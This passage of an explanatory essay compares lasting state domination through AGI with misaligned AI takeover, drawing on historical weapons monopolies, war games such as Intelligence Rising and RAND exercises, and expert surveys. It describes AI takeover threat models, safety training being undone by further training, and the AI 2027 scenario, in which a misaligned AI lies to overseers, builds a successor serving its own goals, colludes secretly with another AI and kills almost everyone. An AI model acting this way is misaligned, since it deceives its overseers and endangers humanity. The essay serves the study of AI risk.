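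The founders also would not have to plan for eternity from the start, because they could make the regime stable for a few decades and then use that time to make it stable for centuries.

The strongest assumption is that the regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Until then a rival could invade it or sabotage its AI, and if Fearon is right about nuclear retaliation, the regime may never dominate every rival. The regime also has to solve alignment, although Finnveden and colleagues think it would face an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and a regime without competitors could use slow and expensive methods. The founders might disagree about which goals to preserve, or decide to let later generations change them by voting. Once the regime was secure, the main external threats would be alien civilisations, the exhaustion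 of usable resources, and physical events that affected the whole universe.

Lock-in need not be bad, since people could use the same methods to protect elections or basic rights. But it greatly increases the harm a bad regime could do. If a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, it has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent, it has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

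People who live their whole lives under either regime might suffer equally. But for someone who counts the value of the next million years, a tyranny that falls within a century removes very little of the total, as long as its survivors can recover. On this view, the original example's loss of 0.5 already assumes lock-in. If only a quarter of dominant states achieved lock-in, the relevant probability would be 5 per cent instead of 20, and the expected loss would fall from 0.10 to about 0.025, well below the 0.09 for an AI takeover.

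### When safer AI is easier to misuse

The two risks are also connected, because alignment research can lower one and raise the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned AI might seize power for itself. But they also argue that nobody could carry out a long plan for world domination with an AI that didn't reliably follow the plan, so a would-be dictator needs alignment research too.

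An aligned AI would not necessarily mistreat anyone, because it could serve the interests of everyone who matters morally. But the methods developers use can point an AI at almost any target. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Constitutional AI, a related method, uses ratings from another AI, and its developers acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. Representation engineering alters the patterns of activity inside a model, and researchers can use it to make the model more honest or more dishonest.

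Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and users often find ways around the refusals. A state would be harder to stop because it could build the AI itself or coerce the people who did, and then train out any refusals it disliked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of further training can undo much of a model's earlier safety training. They also point out that safety researchers commonly aim to make AI "corrigible", or willing to let people correct it, and that this would let a new controller redirect the AI to new ends.

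An AI is statically aligned if its goals match its controllers' goals now, and dynamically aligned if they continue to match when the controllers change their minds. If a government trained an AI to defend its borders and later ordered it to conquer a neighbour, a dynamically aligned AI would switch to the new goal. A statically aligned one would go on defending the borders, which is safer for the neighbour but could be dangerous if the government later had a good reason to change its orders.

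Better alignment can still be worthwhile when it makes misuse more likely. In the original example, an AI takeover counts as a loss of 0.9 and state domination as a loss of 0.5, so replacing every takeover with domination would be an improvement. Alignment would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of domination by more than 1.8 percentage points for each point it took off the chance of takeover. That could happen if many governments would otherwise have found AI too unreliable to use for conquest. If Davidson is right that human rule would be worse, even swapping one point of takeover risk for one point of domination risk would do net harm.

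Some technical work may avoid the tradeoff. An AI with limited goals, such as finishing one task by tonight, has less reason to seek unlimited power than one told to maximise something indefinitely. Robustness researchers try to keep an AI's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which could also make it harder to misuse. Developers might instead build an AI that resists misuse, but few governments would want to buy one.

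Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect more from social measures. Slowing the race would give developers more time to align AI and governments more time to set limits on its use. Independent risk assessments and clear legal liability could also reduce both dangers. They add that social conditions probably have more influence on misuse than on a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on who has access to the AI, what they want and who can stop them. So even if state domination were the smaller risk, people might be able to do more to prevent it.

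### Which version of the claim survives

A typical winning state would probably be less bad than a typical misaligned AI. A selfish state would probably leave most people alive, and it would want some things that people value. Davidson's contrary argument assumes that an AI would keep fairly good values even after the failure that let it take over, but most takeovers would probably happen where developers had failed to give the AI such values.

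It is more plausible to claim only that the worst winning states could do at least as much harm as a misaligned AI. Such a state would have to be extremely cruel or kill most of humanity. For anyone who cares mainly about the distant future, its rule would also have to be nearly permanent. People who think extreme suffering is worse than extinction have especially strong reason to take this possibility seriously.

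Given the losses used here, lasting domination by a state deserves as much concern as an AI takeover if domination is about 1.8 times as likely. None of these arguments shows that it is. A state would have to win the race, gain power over its rivals, use that power selfishly and then keep it.

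## What earlier technological leads were used for

How states have used large technological leads is some evidence of what a state with AGI might do. The most useful case is the atomic bomb, because for four years the United States had a weapon that many of its officials thought decisive, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, had none. In the First Opium War, Britain used its lead against a much weaker state. The Soviet Union built a secret lead in biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them.

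### The race against Germany

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany began a secret military project the following spring. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first and persuaded the American government to start its own research.

All five major powers in the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, compares their programmes and finds that only the United States made a very large commitment. After three slow years, it spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three, and at its peak the project employed about one American in a thousand. Germany started early but never spent nearly as much, and its scientists may not have realised that a uranium bomb would fizzle without fast neutrons. For most of the war, the Americans raced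 against Germany without knowing how little progress it was making.

At least one physicist in the race to build the atomic bomb thought some risks were too great to run for the sake of winning. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton that an atomic explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. As Kuznick recounts, Compton concluded that if this was possible, nobody should ever make the bombs, and that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis". In Armstrong's model, Compton's enmity would be below 1, because he preferred an enemy victory to a catastrophe. Further calculations convinced the physicists that the atmosphere would not ignite, so President Roosevelt never had to decide whether he agreed with Compton.

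By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the American project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan and had already spent most of the project's money. Hamby writes in *Truman and the Bomb* that in April 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told the new president, Harry Truman, that the weapon would probably be ready within four months. The project had been started because of the rivalry with Germany, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May.

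### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, and dropped another on Nagasaki three days after that. The two bombings killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year, most of them civilians. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs (Wellerstein, 2025, *The Most Awful Responsibility*), although a third was only days from being ready when Japan surrendered (National Geographic, 2020).

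Historians still disagree about why Truman used the bomb. Gar Alperovitz argues that Truman wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union as well as defeat Japan. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls that thesis overstated but accepts that Truman expected a large geopolitical advantage. The Nation (2025) argues that the people who built and used the bomb had alternatives.

Whatever Truman's motives, the United States, a democracy, used the atomic bomb on cities almost as soon as it had one. But American bombers had already killed tens of thousands of people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 with ordinary incendiaries. The United States had already decided to destroy cities, and the bomb made this much easier.

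### Four years of monopoly

For some time after the war, the American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it sounded. In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, and too few trained crews and suitable aircraft. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) puts the stockpile at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. Even with the larger stockpile, the United States might not have won a war. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender.

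The monopoly also helped less in diplomacy than American leaders had hoped. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that he turned to international control of atomic energy after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. In February 1948 communists took full control of Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and that summer the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent Britain B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The United States broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

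Many American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was much more confident because he thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord, but low-grade ore was too common for anyone to control. Soviet forces found uranium in Germany that brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow secrets from inside the American project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

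### Restraint or weakness

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. In 1946 Groves wrote that if Americans were realistic, they would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons.

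Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, considered the idea in 1950 and rejected it. It said that an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to give in, that the Soviet army would likely respond by occupying much of western Europe, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. Overconfidence may also have helped keep the peace, since officials who expected the atomic monopoly to last for many years had little reason to hurry.

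This may have been restraint by a democracy, or the lead may have been too small to exploit. Either would explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1946, when it had only a handful of bombs. By July 1948 it had several dozen, and the Berlin crisis gave it a reason to have them ready. That month the secretary of defense, with the unanimous support of the service chiefs, asked Truman to move the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. Truman replied that "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused. His refusal suggests restraint, since a president who was only waiting for more bombs would probably have agreed.

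But Truman's restraint had limits. He approved tests of more powerful designs and tacitly approved NSC-30, a policy under which the military planned for atomic war and the president alone decided whether to start one. He told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make that decision, but that he would make it if necessary.

How the United States treated weaker countries is better evidence of restraint, because a dozen bombs would have been plenty against a country that had none. Truman did not use atomic weapons to stop the communists from winning the Chinese civil war in 1949, although the United States had supported the government they were fighting. But he also had practical reasons to hold back, since bombs designed for cities were poorly suited to a civil war and he wanted to keep them for a possible war in Europe.

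The American nuclear lead was probably too small to defeat the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses, and Truman was also less willing to use the bomb than his position allowed. Democracy is harder to credit for this restraint. In a late 1945 *Fortune* poll, nearly 23 per cent of Americans said their country should have quickly used many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender, and the armed forces wanted easier access to the weapons. Wellerstein describes a policy that depended heavily on how Truman felt about having ordered their use, and a different president might have felt differently.

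### When the weaker side could not retaliate

Britain's lead over China in 1840 was much easier to exploit. The year before, the Chinese official Lin Zexu had confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, most of it from British merchants. Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade.

China had plenty of cannon, but many were old and hard to aim, and its war junks were no match for British ships. Steam power let Britain take the First Opium War inland. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer belonging to the East India Company, could float in about six feet of water, so it could attack forts from shallow channels. It could also tow sailing warships upriver against the wind. In July 1842 British forces captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, which threatened the grain supply to Beijing. A month later they were outside Nanjing, and China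 accepted their terms.

The Treaty of Nanjing gave Britain Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and required China to pay 21 million silver dollars. A further treaty in 1843 exempted British subjects in China from Chinese law. Britain's lead lasted more than twenty years, as China did not begin to build modern steam warships until the 1860s. By then China had lost a second war, to Britain and France, and had to make further concessions.

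Britain did not try to rule China after the First Opium War, partly because it had too few soldiers. For most of the war it had only a few thousand there, in an empire of about 400 million people, and disease killed far more of them than battle did. Britain also mainly wanted trade and money, which were easier to get from a Chinese government that could sign a treaty and collect taxes. AGI might make a shortage of soldiers less of a limit, because automated forces and AI workers that can be copied would make it cheaper to occupy a country. The second reason for restraint would apply only if the winning state still needed something from the people it had defeated.

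In April 1840 the opposition in the House of Commons attacked the government's handling of China, and its motion failed by only nine votes, 271 to 262. Britain's government answered to this elected chamber, although most men and all women could not vote. A free debate there did not prevent the war, and the Chinese, who would suffer from it, had no representatives in the chamber. The British case shows that a government can be accountable at home and still use a lead selfishly against foreigners who can't hit back. The contrast with Truman does not prove that his restraint came from the small size of his lead, because ideas about conquest had changed a good deal by 1948.

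### The attempt to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States officially offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Advisers including Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, named after the two officials who led the work. The financier Bernard Baruch changed it substantially before presenting it to the United Nations. A few days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a rival plan. The table follows Zaidi and Dafoe's account.

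| | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control of atomic work** | A UN authority owns the uranium and runs all dangerous facilities | A UN authority runs dangerous facilities, but private companies can mine and refine uranium | Countries promise not to make or use bombs |
| **American bombs** | The US hands them over in stages once the authority exists | The US gives them up later, after a survey of Soviet resources | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
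| **If a country cheats** | Facilities are spread among countries, so no one is left far behind if the system collapses | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, which no country can veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto remains |

The order of the steps was a serious problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits first, and the United States could then have withdrawn and kept the information. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

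Inspection was a further problem because an inspector with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb project would also have learned where to attack the country. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors, and after August 1945 he was fully committed to building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy probably would not have saved the negotiations. By mid-1946 both governments were using them mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

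The United States kept making bombs throughout. Its offer was still unusual, because countries rarely propose to give up a monopoly on a powerful weapon. But Baruch's terms would have protected that monopoly until the Soviet Union had opened itself to inspection, which weakens the offer as evidence of restraint. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for a joint AI project to meet some of the same obstacles.

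### A treaty that nobody could check

A signed agreement may not be enough either. The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The treaty set up no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

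The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Because the United States had stopped its own programme, the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

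Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme assumed that the Americans were also violating the ban on such weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior manager, said he believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and saw that they had been abandoned or converted to other uses. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could hide its own programme and go on believing in an American one. This is an extreme form of the security dilemma, because the threat the Soviet Union saw didn't exist. It is uncertain how far this belief drove the programme, since it was also convenient for people whose careers depended on the work.

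As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in war. It also got little bargaining power from them, because it couldn't openly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. By contrast, a government could use secret AI for research, spying or sabotage without admitting that it existed.

### Why states kept a weapon that endangered everyone

An all-out nuclear war would have killed huge numbers of people in countries that had no nuclear weapons and no part in the conflict. Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, asks why states did not treat the bomb as a threat to all humanity and get rid of it. Macrosecuritisation is the process by which people come to see something as a danger to everyone that justifies extraordinary measures.

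Part of his answer, summarised in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, is timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Many scientists and some politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, countries had organised their defence around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. Scientists who opposed the much more powerful hydrogen bomb also lost influence. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon and its scientists, recounts that Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb's rapid development in 1949 and 1950. In 1954 the government revoked his security clearance, although nobody had shown that he had breached security.

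Rendall also points to incentives. People widely believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the risk would be about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term, 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over 300 years. Each successive government enjoys most of the benefit of deterrence during its own time in office and leaves much of the risk to other countries and later generations. Rendall doesn't think most voters calculate this way. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, but saw it as a distant problem they could do nothing about.

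In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis Jones (2025) proposes that the routines of nuclear deterrence give states a stable sense of who they are in the world. This could help explain why states keep nuclear weapons even when their leaders admit the danger.

In Rendall's account, a state can put everyone at risk without evil intentions, because its leaders may want only to protect their own people for the next few years. A state racing to AGI could do the same. One objection is that other countries also benefit if deterrence prevents major wars, so deterrence may be less selfish than he suggests. Another is that humanity might have to get through the danger from superintelligence only once, whereas nuclear war could happen in any year. Rendall replies that alignment may be a long, messy process, and that even a solution might not last.

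### What the analogies leave out

These three cases were hand-picked, so they can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Other choices could make leading states look better, as with GPS, which the United States lets the whole world use for free, or worse, as with the machine guns that European armies used in Africa. Even the atomic case might have gone differently by chance. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the decisions passed to Truman, who had known almost nothing about the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore suggest learning more from how people made decisions during the period than from how it ended.

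A lead in AI might also differ from a lead in nuclear weapons. Once a country can reliably destroy its enemy's cities in retaliation, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. But AI has many civilian uses and private companies do most of the work, so one government may find it harder to monopolise. Compliance with a treaty would also be harder to check, because military and civilian AI are often identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The 1946 plans failed even though compliance would have been easier to check.

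These technologies differed from AGI mainly in that they could not act by themselves or replace a workforce. A steamer needed a crew, and a bomb needed thousands of people to make it and an aircrew to deliver it. Some of those people limited what their governments could do, a check that an automated state would largely escape. Fuchs shortened the American nuclear monopoly, and Soviet scientists who defected exposed the biological weapons programme.

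None of these governments had a weapon that could form plans of its own. Anthrax escaped from the plant at Sverdlovsk, but it could not act against efforts to contain it. These cases are evidence about states with a lead, so we can't use them to judge whether a misaligned AI would be worse.

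## War games, written scenarios and surveys

People can explore how a state with AGI might behave by playing the part of its government, writing a story about how events might unfold, or asking experts what they expect. The results depend heavily on who does the imagining and what the organisers tell them to assume.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI, grew out of an exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players. Players came from universities, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and elsewhere, and at least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, on AI or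 AI policy.

Four teams usually play, representing the governments of the United States and China and a technology company from each country. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours. Each turn represents two years. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams can keep their choices secret, and all of them commit before they learn what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

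In the game, research advances through four levels to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. AGI is one form of this. Teams can also win by building up military power, cyber power or influence.

A team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. Several teams often deploy on the last turn, and each rolls separately. If any of the systems is unsafe, the game ends badly for everyone, including teams whose own systems are safe. To take an invented example, if each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80 per cent when one team deploys but only 51 per cent (0.8³) when three do.

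### What the players did

Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not count how many races ended in conflict. The table gives their rough descriptions of how often things happened.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Someone stole AI secrets or a model's weights | Among the commonest events in all games |
| States raced through companies that they funded or supported | Most games |
| States raced each other directly, usually after taking control of companies | A large minority |
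| The team in second place attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few games" |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to get computing power | About a third of the most recent games |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly | A few games, and usually at least one team cheated |
| A team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

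Players who got ahead kept going. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy the chance to wait, and no team took it. Many of these players knew about the dangers of AI, and some had spent much of the game telling the others how important safety was. Companies often neglected safety research until the end and then rushed to catch up. When the American government partnered with a company, the company usually kept the final decision about deployment.

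The attacks by teams in second place resemble the preventive attacks that Katzke and Futerman predict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think players felt justified in attacking because they had no treaty to guarantee their country's independence after a rival deployed its AI. Some attacked even when the leader had worked hard on safety, because they feared that the power and values of the government controlling the AI would become permanent.

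The facilitators thought that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power. A team had to build its army in public but could often prepare its cyber forces in secret, and many players seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer rules than a military one. Late in a game, one side often led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a theft on the last turn could reverse the lead.

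The games offer some evidence about haste and war, but almost none about whether a winning state would pursue narrow aims. Players race, negotiate and fight, but once someone deploys radically transformative AI, the game is nearly over and the facilitator describes what follows. The AI spreads Chinese values if China wins and Western values if the United States does. Players don't have to govern the world for the next twenty years or decide whether to keep a promise to a defeated rival.

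Running the games made the facilitators more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they consider this outcome far better than a global catastrophe. However, a winner that left other countries independent would do little of what people fear from a dominant state, so we can learn little from this about how they would rank actual domination against catastrophe. They also admit it is hard to see what would stop China, or any other winner, from breaking such an agreement.

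### How much the rules explain

The same three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the games, judged the players' actions and helped write the paper. They worked partly from memory, since they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also shared their experiences along the way, so their recollections are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this.

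Some findings follow partly from the rules. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and arranged it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. That governments were usually too slow is therefore unsurprising. In a typical game, a score for global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, but the facilitators decided how much each event reduced it.

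The approaching end of the game may also have encouraged attacks. A player who bombs a data centre on the last turn doesn't have to live with the consequences, as a real government would. In the repeated model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint is harder when AGI is likely to arrive soon, and the last turn of a game creates a similar pressure. Real states would also face some of this pressure if they believed that a rival's AGI would leave them no further chance to act.

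Few players had much in common with the people they were playing. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off, and lived in Europe or North America. Teams playing China took AI safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States, and often behaved more predictably, but this may only show how such players imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

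The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to attribute to who was playing, because people who worry about AI are probably more willing than most to wait. A real executive under pressure from shareholders might wait even less often. But the players faced no real danger, and someone who believed the AI might actually kill their children could easily behave differently.

Some games went well, usually because states coordinated or teams paused before reaching AGI and checked that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such pauses may be less realistic. Still, players found these options under the same rules that led to the wars, so conflict was tempting under those rules but not inevitable.

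### Practising for a crisis in Washington

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, all the players are on the same side. They play the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security, and they have two hours to respond to a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. These took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per exercise. RAND has since said that it has run hundreds of simulations in total.

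*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the government for support because its system has crossed a threshold that the company claims is AGI.

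Players had to judge whether either claim was believable. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies. They also looked for ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures.

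This fits the earlier argument that a race encourages governments to avoid scrutiny. It also suggests that officials who read the same intelligence reports could recommend opposite policies because they disagree about what AGI is and what it would do. But six groups are too few to show how common each view is in Washington, and players who already wanted to confront China may have found the arguments for a first-mover advantage more convincing.

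*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND scenario, in which four groups had to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They most needed to find out who or what was responsible. A government under attack may not know whether it is facing a hostile state or an escaped AI. If it mistook an escaped AI for a Chinese weapon, it might retaliate against China and start a war that neither government wanted.

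Other exercises have found similar weaknesses in how governments respond. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis, and that governments relied on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them. These exercises did not use the rules of Intelligence Rising, so they give some independent support to its picture of governments as slow and less informed than companies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten exercises with 119 participants about AI and biological weapons. It proposes better monitoring of who is acquiring dangerous capabilities, and earlier warning of outbreaks.

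RAND intends these exercises to help officials prepare, and they are better suited to that than to prediction. In Two Moonshots, the organisers decide in advance what China does, so China's moves can't change in response to the players' advice. A plan to sabotage Chinese data centres might look sensible to the players because none of them has to decide whether to retaliate. CNAS recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against Chinese AI development. To learn much from it, they would need a team playing China, preferably one that knows the country well.

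### The two endings of AI 2027

In a written scenario, the writers choose every move. The best-known example about AGI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes in detail a race between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Kokotajlo and his co-authors predict this race but do not endorse it. They had also run tabletop exercises, so the scenario and the games are not entirely independent evidence.

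In the story, an imaginary American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain has a system that is much better at AI research than people are, and its staff find signs that the system is misaligned. China is close behind. The story splits in two when a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

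In the race ending, the committee carries on, and the misaligned AI designs a successor that serves the misaligned AI's goals. Because each government fears the other, both hand over more and more work to their AI systems. The American and Chinese systems eventually negotiate a peace that includes a new shared AI, which secretly serves neither country. In 2030 the shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

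In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the system, discovers that the system has been lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain then builds AI whose reasoning people can follow, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. To protect its lead during the delay, the American government gives OpenBrain the computing power of rival American companies. China's AI is misaligned and makes a secret deal with the American AI at the Chinese government's expense. The Chinese government later falls, and a world government emerges that the United States largely controls.

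The authors clearly treat the second ending as the better one, since most people live and become much richer, though they say they don't recommend it as a plan. But if one committee member had secretly told the engineers to make the AI loyal to him, it would have ended in a dictatorship. Merging the companies' computing power allowed more time for safety research, but it would also have made such a coup easier.

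For China's leaders, the slowdown ending means losing power and their country losing its independence. If they expected this, they would have little reason to welcome an American decision to slow down while keeping the lead. They might attack, as the teams in second place did in many games of Intelligence Rising. The scenario avoids a major war in this ending, but it could have included one with few other changes.

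Writing a scenario like this can reveal gaps in a theory. To describe how a small group could seize power through AI, the writer has to explain who gives the order, why the engineers obey and what rival governments are doing in the meantime. But added detail makes a story more persuasive while making it less likely to come true exactly as written. The two endings are not necessarily equally likely, and comparing them doesn't show how probable either is.

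In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It judged that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and that most of the predictions without numbers were roughly on track. In the scenario, the committee's decision comes about 30 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, it would come after about 46 months, in early 2029, though progress may not continue at that rate. The comparison tested forecasts about things like AI capabilities and spending, but nobody can yet test the parts about a misaligned superintelligence or how governments would treat it.

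### What researchers and the public fear

Surveys can show whether AI experts are more afraid of rulers or of AI itself. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 experts about both, in the same survey that produced the forecasts of technological progress given earlier. All of them had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and about 15 per cent of those invited took part. AI has changed so much since then that the answers are now mainly of historical interest. The experts' combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

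The researchers asked respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved: none, a little, substantial or extreme. Seventy-three per cent of respondents chose substantial or extreme for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. This was one of the five scenarios that worried them most, along with false information, manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful weapons, and growing inequality. Fewer than 71 per cent expressed that much concern about a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong, which was not among the top five.

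In 2023, more AI researchers were seriously concerned about oppressive rulers than about AI with the wrong goals. That doesn't mean they thought a state could do as much harm. They may have considered oppression more likely, since AI already helps rulers watch and censor people. The scenario was about rulers and their own populations, and did not mention AGI, a race or domination of other countries. People who build AI systems also have no special knowledge of how dictators behave.

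When the researchers asked for probabilities, the answers were more alarming. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The researchers did not ask how likely it was that one state would permanently dominate the world. A better test of the comparison would be to ask the same people how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

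Public opinion about the race is clearer, at least in the United States. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for their government. Eighty per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so a sponsor's preference for slower development is unlikely to explain the result.

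But the poll's question did not mention China. People who want careful rules may also want their country to win, and some would probably answer differently if told that slower progress would let a rival get ahead. They may also have been thinking of safety rules about scams or stolen data rather than about an AI that nobody can stop. The poll is good evidence that most Americans in 2025 did not want fast AI development regardless of the risk, but it did not measure how much risk they would accept to avoid losing to China.

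## What the United States and China say and do

American and Chinese leaders both say they want their country to lead in AI, though governments sometimes act differently from their stated aims. A country could lead by using AI in the most factories, or by selling the most popular models, without anyone in its government trying to build superintelligence. Rivalry over AI in general is therefore only weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

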